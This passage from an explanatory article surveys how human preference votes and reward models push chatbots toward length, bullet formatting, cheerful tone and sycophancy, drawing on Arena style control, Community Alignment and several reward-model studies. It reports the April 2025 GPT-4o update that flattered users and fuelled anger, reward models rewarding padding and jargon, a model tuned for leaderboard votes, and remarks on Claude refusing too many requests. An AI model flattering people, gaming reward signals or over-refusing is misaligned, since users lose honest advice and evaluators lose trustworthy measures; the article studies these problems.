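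The preference for indirect language also means that the earlier finding that annotators vote against hedges does not apply to every kind of question. People want a direct answer when they ask for the capital of Vanuatu, but when they ask about a troubled relationship they may prefer "you could talk to him about it" to "end it", even if ending it is better advice.

### Criticism of the user and criticism of the subject

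In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism had a win rate 12 points higher than answers that did the reverse, with length held constant. This is consistent with the dataset's margin of almost zero for agreement, because an answer can criticise a topic without disagreeing with the user, as when someone asks what to wear and the answer criticises the fashion industry.

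Annotators may have rejected such criticism because it was irrelevant, like the advice on sustainability for someone who wanted a formal outfit. Emphasising sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points in this dataset, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant. Similarly, a model trained on people's dislike of irrelevant criticism could learn to leave out relevant criticism.

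Reddit voters had the opposite preference, favouring comments that were critical and emphasised harms and negative consequences. Someone asking for legal advice has good reason to want to know what could go wrong. Reddit voters are also mostly bystanders, who can enjoy a blunt comment because it is aimed at somebody else, whereas Community Alignment annotators read answers to their own questions. This difference could explain some of the contrast, but the datasets also differ in their subjects and in who wrote the answers. Researchers could test this explanation by showing the same critical answer to the person who asked the question and to a stranger.

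Human comparisons provide less evidence about praise. In the closest figures, from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, people favoured validation of valid claims about the user's own actions or work by 15.1% in HH-RLHF and 11.5% on Arena. Because those claims were valid, the figures don't measure a preference for flattery. A better test would give people two replies to their own work, which has a known flaw, and ask them to choose one. Both replies would praise the work equally, but only one would mention the flaw.

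### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most public case of an over-agreeable model began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started to release an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. All users had it by the next day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

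OpenAI gave two explanations within a few days. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, said that the company had put too much weight on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

In its second post, on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial separately. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and did not publish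 results that separated the effects of the changes.

Unlike a pairwise comparison, a thumbs-up rates a single answer, and it comes from a user who chose to press the button. In a comparison, the same person judges two answers to the same prompt, so her mood and her interest in the subject apply equally to both. A thumbs-up may partly reflect the user's mood. Someone who has just been told that her business plan is brilliant may press the button without thinking about what a more critical answer would have told her.

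OpenAI did use side-by-side comparisons in this episode, but to test the update. Before a release, it gives the new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how much they use the model. These tests suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results.

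OpenAI did not say what made up its primary reward signal. If human comparisons contributed to it, they may have helped restrain sycophancy while the thumbs data encouraged it. The episode is therefore weak evidence that pairwise comparisons make models flatter people. It is better evidence that users' immediate reactions can favour a model that its developer decides to withdraw after a weekend of wider use.

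### Sycophancy before preference training

If human comparisons were the main source of sycophancy, training on them should make models noticeably more sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this prediction in three families of small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training. They tested whether each copy gave up a correct answer under pressure, agreed with the user's opinions and showed social sycophancy, using Cheng and colleagues' measure for the last.

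Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In SmolLM3, this stage raised the social score from 41.2% to 76.6%, and preference training then lowered it to 74.2%. Across three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and made no difference in one. The largest increase was from 84.8% to 92.0%, for Tülu 3 on questions about opinions. Sharma and colleagues also noticed sycophancy before reinforcement learning began.

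These results are evidence against the idea that preference training creates sycophancy in models that had none, but they don't settle how much human choices contribute. If the preference stage used AI judgments, its effects would be weak evidence of what people like. Human choices can also influence a model earlier. OpenAI says that the example answers it uses for fine-tuning come from people or from existing models. If those existing models were trained on human comparisons, a new model could pick up some of their agreeable habits by imitation before its own preference training.

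## Formatting, emojis and tone

The four-paragraph answer about tomatoes could give the same advice as a list under a heading, with one bullet each for ripe, unripe and cut tomatoes and the words "on the counter" in bold. Chatbots usually produce this layout in Markdown, a notation that uses asterisks for bold and hash signs for headings.

Layout may win votes because it makes an answer easier to use, as it did for the website that Morkes and Nielsen tested. A reader with a cut tomato can go straight to the bullet about cut tomatoes. But neat layout may also have a halo effect, making the facts seem more reliable than they are. A list can also leave out words like "because" and "unless", which may make a gap in the reasoning harder to notice. The last two points are conjecture, but they show why a vote for the bulleted answer is hard to interpret.

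### Style control on Arena

The best-known attempt to separate presentation from content is LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran Arena. The site's ordinary ranking gives each model a Bradley–Terry score β, and style control adds four terms for differences between the two answers:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z values compare the answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates the model scores β and the style weights γ together from all the votes. If visitors tend to choose longer answers whichever model wrote them, the weight on length is positive, and models that write long answers get lower scores than they would without it. The adjusted ranking uses only the β scores.

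Each z starts as a relative difference, which for length is

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

LMSYS illustrates this with two gaps of 20 tokens. An answer of 520 tokens is about as long as one of 500, and the formula gives 20/1020, or 0.02. An answer of 40 tokens is twice as long as one of 20, and the formula gives 20/60, or 0.33. The second gap therefore counts about 17 times as much as the first. The team then rescaled the features so that their weights could be compared:

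| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered more than formatting. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of the time, and an answer one standard deviation ahead on lists would win 51%. These figures assume that the regression's units are standard deviations, as is usual in this kind of rescaling. Leaving length out of the regression more than triples the weight on lists, probably because answers with lists also tend to be longer. The weight on length hardly changes when formatting is left out.

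Movva and colleagues found a much larger effect of formatting in Arena votes than LMSYS did. With word count held constant, answers with more Markdown had a win rate 19 percentage points higher than those with less. By LMSYS's weights, the difference would be only 4 points, with an answer winning 52% of the time when it is one unit ahead on lists, headings and bold text together and 48% when it is one unit behind.

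Much of the disagreement may arise because LMSYS's regression controls for which model wrote each answer, while Movva and colleagues' does not. If better models use more Markdown, Movva and colleagues' figure partly measures model quality. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers, where layout may matter less.

### How the ranking changed

LMSYS wanted to know why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high in 2024, and why Claude ranked lower than many users expected. The adjustments moved both:

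| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The changes were similar on hard prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to joint first and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh. Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts, although the team wrote in its summary that it also rose substantially.

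Ranks can exaggerate these effects. Arena gives models the same rank when their scores are too close to distinguish, and five models started in sixth place, so a modest change in score could move one of them many places. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than adjusting for length alone, even though formatting has the smaller weights. A feature with a small weight can still greatly change the score of a model that uses it unusually often or rarely, and when length is left out of the regression, the formatting terms also capture part of its effect.

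Refusals, as well as layout, affected the original ranking. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes the model's distinctive style of lists and line breaks, but adds that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Style control does not adjust for refusals. When Movva and colleagues reversed votes that had favoured unsafe answers over refusals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. That gain overstates how much refusals had lowered Claude's score, because reversing the votes rewards refusals instead of ignoring them.

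LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. A model that explains its reasoning step by step will write longer answers and may also get more of them right. Style control would then remove credit the model had earned. A recipe in numbered steps raises the same problem, because the list is part of what makes the answer good. The team said it hoped to run randomised trials, which would address this directly.

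A spring 2025 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, still had a separate column for the style-controlled rank. A preview of Grok-3 was joint first without style control and third with it. Style control now seems to be the default, since LLM Reference, an outside site that tracks rankings, labels Arena's October 2026 text ranking as the style-controlled default view. The style-control weights had changed little between April and July 2025, according to *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published by LMArena, as Arena was then called.

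Arena has since used the same method on other biases. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in March 2026 the site began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. The votes from these chats favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

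*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) counted how often chosen and rejected answers contained particular kinds of formatting. It used 49,865 votes from Arena and 169,927 GPT-4 verdicts from AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares its own answers with another model's.

| Answers containing | Arena visitors: chosen | Arena visitors: rejected | GPT-4: chosen | GPT-4: rejected |
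|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| Lists | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Links | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Emojis | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

These shares set a minimum for the win rates on Arena. If no pair had bold text in both answers, the answer with bold text won 7.6 times for every 4.5 times it lost, or 63% of the time. Pairs with bold text in both answers add equally to both shares, so removing them can only raise the figure. For lists, the minimum is 55%. But the chosen answers were also longer, averaging 192 words compared with 160, and these figures don't adjust for length. Emojis were rare, and visitors barely favoured them.

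The team conclude that GPT-4's preferences for formatting are usually stronger than people's. Its preference for bold text on AlpacaEval is consistent with this, but in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 also labelled, bold text appeared in 3.2% of chosen answers and 2.6% of rejected ones, and exclamation marks were slightly more common in the rejected ones. GPT-4 had scored each UltraFeedback answer on four qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the average decided the winner. The team suggest that this scoring method reduced the influence of format. The three datasets also contain different answers, so differences between them can't be attributed to the judge alone.

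Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took answers that used one kind of formatting and removed only that formatting, making 200 pairs for each kind. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, with emojis 86.8% and with a list 75.8%, counting each tie as half a win. Because the wording was meant to be the same, these figures are much better evidence of a format bias than the counts from Arena. But they come from an AI judge, and nobody asked people to compare the same pairs.

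Other AI judges chose differently. Of six open models that the team tested, five preferred bold text, four of them at least 95% of the time. The rate at which the models chose the version with emojis ranged from 15% to 97%. A developer who used the model at 97% as a judge could end up with a chatbot that fills its answers with emojis, even though Arena's visitors showed little preference for them.

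### People who prefer paragraphs

The strongest preference that Movva and colleagues found in Community Alignment was against plain paragraphs. Answers written in paragraphs won about 26% of the time and answers with bullet points about 74%, a gap of 48 percentage points. The analysis held only length constant, so if the bulleted answers also made more concrete suggestions, which these annotators liked, part of the gap would be due to the suggestions.

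Annotators also disagreed about this feature more than any other. To measure disagreement, the team gave each annotator a separate weight for it, and assumed that the weights follow a bell curve across annotators:

β_annotator ~ Normal(β, τ²)

Here β is the average taste and τ is how widely people vary around it. For paragraphs against bullets, τ was 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. The team estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. If they calculated that share directly from the normal distribution, β is about −0.38, so someone one standard deviation more favourable to paragraphs than average would be almost indifferent. The average combines a large majority who prefer bullets, many of them strongly, with a minority who prefer paragraphs.

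An annotator's preference for lists also helped to predict her other choices. When the team estimated this preference from 16 of her conversations, accuracy on the rest improved by about 1.1 points, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The gain is small, but it comes from adjusting a single feature.

The second most divisive feature was whether a request for a piece of writing was answered with finished prose or with an outline or template. Annotators' preferences may have differed because people plan to use the answer in different ways, rather than because of taste. For example, one person who asks for a letter to her landlord may want text she can send, while another may want a structure to fill in.

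The effect of style also depends on the kind of question. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, fitted an economic model of consumer demand to Arena votes, letting tastes vary with the prompt. Bold text, tables and lists added most to an answer's appeal when people wanted information or practical guidance, which would include the question about tomatoes. Complex language helped in mathematics and coding but usually hurt in practical guidance. Caoui also finds that people differ mainly over style, including tone, length and formatting. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its estimates depend on the demand model's assumptions.

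### Cheerful, neutral and dismissive answers

In 2025, Arena extended its regression to tone. For LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the team had Gemini 2.0 Flash label each chatbot's side of a conversation on a five-step scale, ignoring what the user had written. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or encouraging, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "negative" meant slightly dismissive or mildly critical. These are the win rates of the tone on the left against the tone at the top:

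| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These win rates are not adjusted for answer length or for which model wrote the answer. The team caution that positive answers may also be better answers, and their samples show how this could happen. The sample negative answer scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, but it also gets a simple puzzle about her sisters wrong, giving seven instead of one, so it would deserve to lose whatever its tone. The sample very positive answer, about an actor's dog, is full of emojis but also has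 several times as much detail as the question needs, so people who vote for it could be responding to its length.

When the regression included only the models, emojis and tone, a very positive tone had a weight of 0.042. Adding length and formatting reduced it to 0.029, so about a third of the apparent benefit came from the layout and length of cheerful answers. Length had a weight of 0.238 in the same expanded regression, but the two weights aren't strictly comparable. If the team rescaled tone like the other features, a rare tone would get a small weight even if it mattered a great deal whenever it appeared.

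Emojis had almost no weight (−0.004), which agrees with the small difference in Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' counts. Visitors seem to like cheerful answers, which often contain emojis, without caring much about the emojis themselves.

Neutral answers did poorly, which Arena interprets as a preference for emotional expression over dry facts. But negative answers lost to every other tone, so users didn't reward every kind of emotion. Very negative answers did better than negative ones, and the team think this is because some users ask to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me". Another possible reason is that the label also covers blunt corrections, which many people would prefer to a polite attempt to answer a question with a false premise. In the sample very negative answer, a user asks when Egypt was moved across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and the chatbot replies that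 this never happened and that the question is nonsense.

The labels also mix criticism with rudeness, so the 78% doesn't measure how often people reject useful criticism. A reply that calmly pointed out a mistake in a guide the user had written on storing vegetables might count as neutral, while one that agreed with her in a bored tone might count as negative.

Caoui's estimates from Arena show a similar pattern for tone, with users preferring positive answers to neutral ones and strongly disliking negative or tentative answers. Movva and colleagues found that an informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations and emojis, was popular on Arena. In PRISM, however, that tone counted against an answer more than any other feature, while a neutral and formal tone raised the win rate by 9 points. Many people would find a string of exclamation marks flippant in an answer on one of PRISM's controversial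 subjects.

### A version of Llama 4 made for votes

In April 2025, a model that Meta had entered as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" did extremely well on Arena. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains that it was not the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released to the public. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy did not match what Arena expected from developers. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the released version to the site and changed its rules.

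The statement leaves out how Meta customised the model. Meta could have trained it on human comparisons, given it different standing instructions or picked the most popular of several versions. When Arena adjusted its ranking for style and sentiment, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 both fell, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Some of Maverick's success was therefore associated with its presentation, although the adjustment may also have removed credit for better content that happened to come in a livelier style.

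The episode shows that a developer thought it worthwhile to tune a model for votes, and that one version's high rank is poor evidence about another version with nearly the same name. It does not show that the experimental version was worse to use. Arena visitors judge a few answers at a time, and someone who enjoys an exuberant reply once might tire of the style after a week of using the same chatbot at work. Testing that would require following the same people for longer.

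## What a reward model learns from the choices

Developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will choose, but its training data don't include the reasons for those choices. If people chose bulleted answers because the advice in them was better, the reward model can lower its loss by giving higher scores to good advice, to bullets or to both. Any feature that helps predict the winner can affect the score, whether or not people cared about it.

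A feature that both answers share gains no weight from their comparison, because it adds the same amount to both scores. If every answer in a dataset opens with a greeting, how the reward model scores a missing greeting will depend on something other than the comparisons, such as the language model it was trained from. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that any bonus that depends only on the prompt cancels out in the same way.

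### A weight with the wrong sign

The invented annotator who compared answers about tomatoes added 0.5 to an answer's score for each useful fact and subtracted 0.2 for every 100 words. In every pair, one answer was 200 words longer than the other, and it won 60% of the time because it usually had more useful facts.

Suppose a reward model can see only the length of each answer and adds w to the score for every 100 words. The longer answer is then always 2w ahead, and the average loss is

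loss(w) = −0.6 · log σ(2w) − 0.4 · log σ(−2w)

The slope of this curve is 2(σ(2w) − 0.6), so the loss is lowest where σ(2w) = 0.6. Solving for w gives

2w = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.4, so w ≈ +0.2

The annotator's own weight on length was −0.2, so the reward model has learned the opposite of her preference. If someone adds 200 words of padding to an answer, the reward model gives the padded version a 60% chance of winning, but she would choose it only 40% of the time.

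Testing the reward model on more of her choices would barely reveal the mistake. Always picking the longer answer predicts 60% of them correctly, and knowing her real weights would raise that to only 64%. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes the general problem, in which a learned reward has low error on test data but produces bad behaviour when a system is trained to maximise it.

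The reward model would learn the correct sign for length if it could also count the facts. Let a be its weight for each fact and w its weight for each 100 words. The pairs in which the longer answer has two more facts require 2a + 2w = 0.6, and those in which it has only padding require 2w = −0.4. This gives a = 0.5 and w = −0.2, the annotator's real weights. But this works only because the longer answer in some pairs has only padding. If every extra 100 words brought one more fact, the choices would determine only the sum, a + w = 0.3, and a reward model that put all the weight on length would fit them perfectly.

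Different pairs would also help. Suppose the longer answer has two more facts than the shorter one in half the pairs and two fewer in the rest, so that length and content vary independently. The longer answer then wins 65% of the first half and 20% of the second, or 42% overall. A reward model given only length would learn a weight of about −0.16, which is a little too small but has the right sign.

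### When the reward model can read the answers

Real reward models take the whole text as input, so in principle they could learn to recognise useful facts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how well reward models separate two features that tend to occur together. They took answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, which have scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and chose the winner of each pair with a formula that weighted truthfulness at ¼ and following instructions at ¾. They trained the reward models on the text and the winners, but not the scores. They varied the correlation between the two features in the training data, then tested the models on new pairs.

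| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation in the test | Accuracy, negative correlation in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy fell by about five points on the negatively correlated pairs even when the two qualities were uncorrelated in training, so those pairs may simply be harder. Training on correlated qualities lowered accuracy further, from 64.5% to 57.8%. Little of this decline shows up on the ordinary test, where accuracy (middle column) drops by less than two points. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would face in practice.

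Kobalczyk and van der Schaar expect a similar problem with completeness and brevity, because complete answers are rarely succinct. Without examples of answers that are both complete and succinct, a reward model can't learn how much people value each quality.

Annotators can create misleading correlations when they write their own prompts. In an example from the same paper, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and like them. Other people ask simpler questions and might dislike the same jargon. A reward model trained without information about who is asking could learn to favour jargon on medical topics, and would then give high scores to answers that a patient can't follow.

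Commonly used reward models seem to rely on style. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many of them score close to chance on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test that controls for style.

### Five features tested one at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran five experiments, including the one in which they found that people disliked padding. The other four covered list formatting, technical jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. In each, the team compared two rewrites of the same answer, one with more of the feature and one with less.

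The team took this method from *RATE* (2024), which applied it to several leading reward models and found that length affected their scores much less than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested.

The other features also had 100 questions each, and those for lists and jargon again came from Arena. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared to classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language technology. Online workers judged the pairs for every feature except vagueness. Three of the authors judged the vagueness pairs because the questions needed specialist knowledge, so those labels come from people who knew what the study was testing.

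The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and their developers had trained all of them on the same collection of preference data, Skywork. The figures are averages across the four:

| Feature added | Reward models preferred the version with more of it | People preferred it | Reward models disagreed with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
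| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | At most 44% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | Over 50% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 40.6% |

The limit of 44% for length follows from the average disagreement across the five features, which was 39.4%.

The reward models and the people both liked lists, so a preference for lists is not necessarily a mistake in the reward model. However, the paper's appendix repeats the instruction for removing agreeable language where it should give the one for removing the list. This is probably a copying error, but if the team used that instruction, the two versions may not have differed as intended.

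The reward models favoured jargon in about half of the pairs, while people rejected it in about four out of five. If the two sets of choices were independent, they would differ on 49% of pairs. They actually differed on more than half, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting which technical answers people would accept. For length, independent choices would differ on 53% of pairs, and the reward models' choices differed from people's less often than that.

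The sycophancy result is weaker evidence about the reward models, because the people didn't agree among themselves. Their agreement averaged 0.74, and three people choosing at random would average 0.75. The majority choices may therefore be largely chance, and a reward model can't be expected to match them. AI judges, by contrast, chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced human annotators with these judges could add a preference for sycophantic answers that the people in this experiment didn't have.

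A reward model might also pick up features beyond these five. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined how one reward model scored 50 pairs of answers and identified six tendencies that might make its scores misleading, including giving higher scores to redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. An answer that claims to be "80% sure" could therefore score higher because it sounds precise, even if nobody had worked out the 80%.

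### Looking for the cause in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork. When only one answer had a list, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The team argue that reward models can learn to use such imbalances as shortcuts and exaggerate them.

The numbers for lists can be explained without the reward model exaggerating the preference for them. A model that learned only the 65.5% win rate would score answers with lists ln(0.655 / 0.345), or 0.64, higher, so the list would score higher in every pair of otherwise equal answers. The 89.5% in the experiment is how often the list scored higher, not by how much, so it can't be compared directly with the 65.5%.

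The reward models' preference for length and vagueness is harder to explain. The team report that the correlation between these features and people's choices was about the same in the training data as in the experiment, where people mostly rejected both. A reward model that had copied this pattern would have scored long or vague answers lower, but these reward models scored them higher. Across the five features, the average correlation with preferences was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. Because the signs are opposite, the reward models can't merely have exaggerated what people liked. They may have treated padding and broad statements as content, like the reward model whose only input was length, but the study didn't test that.

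Zhang, Xiong and colleagues provide a closer match between training data and a reward model. They counted kinds of formatting and tone in RLHFlow, a mixture of preference datasets, and then tested FsfairX, a reward model trained on it, with answers that differed in only one of them:

| Feature | Share of preferred answers | Share of rejected answers | FsfairX preferred the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
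| Bold text | 2.4% | 1.7% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 15.0% | 10.8% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.2% | 1.9% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 5.6% | 5.2% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.4% | 15.9% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15.0% |

FsfairX favoured all four features that were more common in the preferred answers and disfavoured the two that were more common in the rejected ones. Bold text appeared in only about 2% of answers, but FsfairX favoured it almost every time.

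Zephyr, a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, fits the pattern less well. The team computed its implied rewards from the probabilities it gives to answers, and these rewards favoured exclamation marks 72% of the time. The paper calls this consistent with the training data, but exclamation marks were slightly more common in UltraFeedback's rejected answers. Zephyr's preferences matched the direction of the imbalance in the data for only two of the six features, links and affirmative tone. Imbalances in the training data are therefore an unreliable predictor of a model's preferences.

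### How few examples are enough

An experiment that changes the training data gives stronger evidence of cause. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every answer with bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs. They then added a small number of new pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected one was the same answer without it. After training a reward model on each mixture, they tested it on 200 pairs for each kind of formatting:

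| Biased pairs added | Preferred bold text | Preferred lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The team started from 71,600 pairs. If the percentages are shares of that number, about 100 pairs were enough to raise the preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%, and about 500 raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

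The effect is less surprising than these percentages make it look, because the original data no longer contained any lists. All the evidence about lists came from the new pairs, and the list won every one. By the formula for the length-only reward model, the best weight for a feature that wins every pair is ln(1/0), which is infinite. Adding more pairs makes the weight grow faster during training, but even a few will raise it, since no pairs lower it.

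In ordinary data, some answers with lists lose, and 100 biased pairs would be outnumbered by thousands of others. So the experiment doesn't show that a few careless annotators could make a reward model favour lists if the rest of the data already contained plenty of them. The result is more worrying for rare features. If a dataset of 70,000 pairs has only 100 in which one answer uses a table, those 100 choices determine what the reward model learns about tables.

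In the first row, the team had removed all bold text from the training data, and the reward model still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. Sampling error is about seven points in either direction, so this is only weak evidence of a preference, but deleting a feature doesn't guarantee that the reward model will be neutral about it.

### Training on half of each answer

Since annotators read the beginning of an answer more closely than the end, a reward model might learn mostly from openings. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested how much of each answer a reward model needs. They cut both answers in every pair to the same percentage of their original length, keeping the beginning, and trained a small reward model on the result. They then measured how often it gave the better answer a higher score on RewardBench, a standard test. The preprint of *Shallow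 Preference Signals* includes the same test on SHP, the dataset of Reddit comments:

| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

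Reward models trained on only the first half of each answer did about as well as those trained on full answers, and better when the data came from RLHFlow. DPO gave similar results. A Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against a standard opponent rose from 21.5% to 24.9% after training on full Skywork answers, and to 25.2% after training on only the first halves.

Accuracy in some categories changed much more than the totals did. When the team kept 40% of each Skywork answer, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, so the later parts of answers did contain something useful for chat. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. With RLHFlow, keeping half of each answer raised accuracy on reasoning from 59.8% to 83.7%. The team suggest that cutting removes noise, but a jump that large may also mean that results for such a small model vary a lot between training runs.

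One explanation for the main result is that people reward strong openings. Another is that the pairs are easy to judge, because a good answer is usually good throughout and its first half is often enough to identify it. In the paper's example, two answers differ on whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, and each states its conclusion in the first sentence. Anyone who knows the right number can stop reading there, but the rest of the answer is just as important to someone who wants to understand why.

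The team cut the answers in a way that also preserves their relative lengths. If one answer has 400 words and the other 200, their first halves have 200 and 100. A reward model that relied on length could still do so.

Qi and colleagues used SHP, which contains Reddit comments written by people, to check whether the result was peculiar to text that models write one word at a time. The result held, so it probably isn't. But people who start a comment well usually finish it well too, so this doesn't show whether openings are especially informative or the pairs are just easy to judge. Training on only the second half of each answer would be more informative. If that worked equally well, openings would have no special importance. Researchers could also join the opening of a good answer to the ending of a bad one and see whether people noticed.

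Whichever explanation is right, a reward model trained on only the first halves of answers scores almost as well overall on RewardBench as one trained on full answers. RewardBench must therefore contain few pairs that depend on the ending. A reward model could do well on it and still miss a dangerous mistake in the last paragraph of a medical answer. The team warns that training on cut answers may improve test scores while moving models further from what people value.

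### Length as a legitimate signal

A reward model that favours longer answers isn't always wrong. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for removing length bias, acknowledges that people often like detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. It leaves open whether the correlation between length and preference should be zero. Hu and colleagues similarly attribute most of length's advantage to the information that longer answers contain.

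In the tomato example, the weight of +0.2 gave the best possible predictions for a reward model whose only input was length. The same weight would be a mistake in a dataset with more padding. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) similarly describes the features that reward models rely on as correlated with one another, each carrying some information about quality. Removing a feature entirely would also remove that information.

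Fein and colleagues therefore treat length as a problem only when it affects the choice between equally correct answers, or when a reward model prefers a wrong answer because it is longer. They test this on school maths problems, because a solution can be padded or shortened without becoming wrong. The standard is harder to apply to advice about tomatoes, where four more sentences usually change the advice.

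The right weight on length also depends on the material. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding superficial clues in datasets, found that length and formatting were the main clues in the Focus part of the RewardBench 2 test, and that they pointed to the *rejected* answer. A reward model that had learned from Arena to favour long, formatted answers would do badly on those pairs, although its weights might be right for Arena.

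In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, the best length is shorter for summaries than for creative writing. A reward model can learn this difference, because the effect of the prompt doesn't cancel out when it changes how much length matters, but it needs both long and short answers to each kind of request. If the training data contain only short summaries and long stories, the model can't learn from them what people think of a long summary.

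## How training enlarges a small preference

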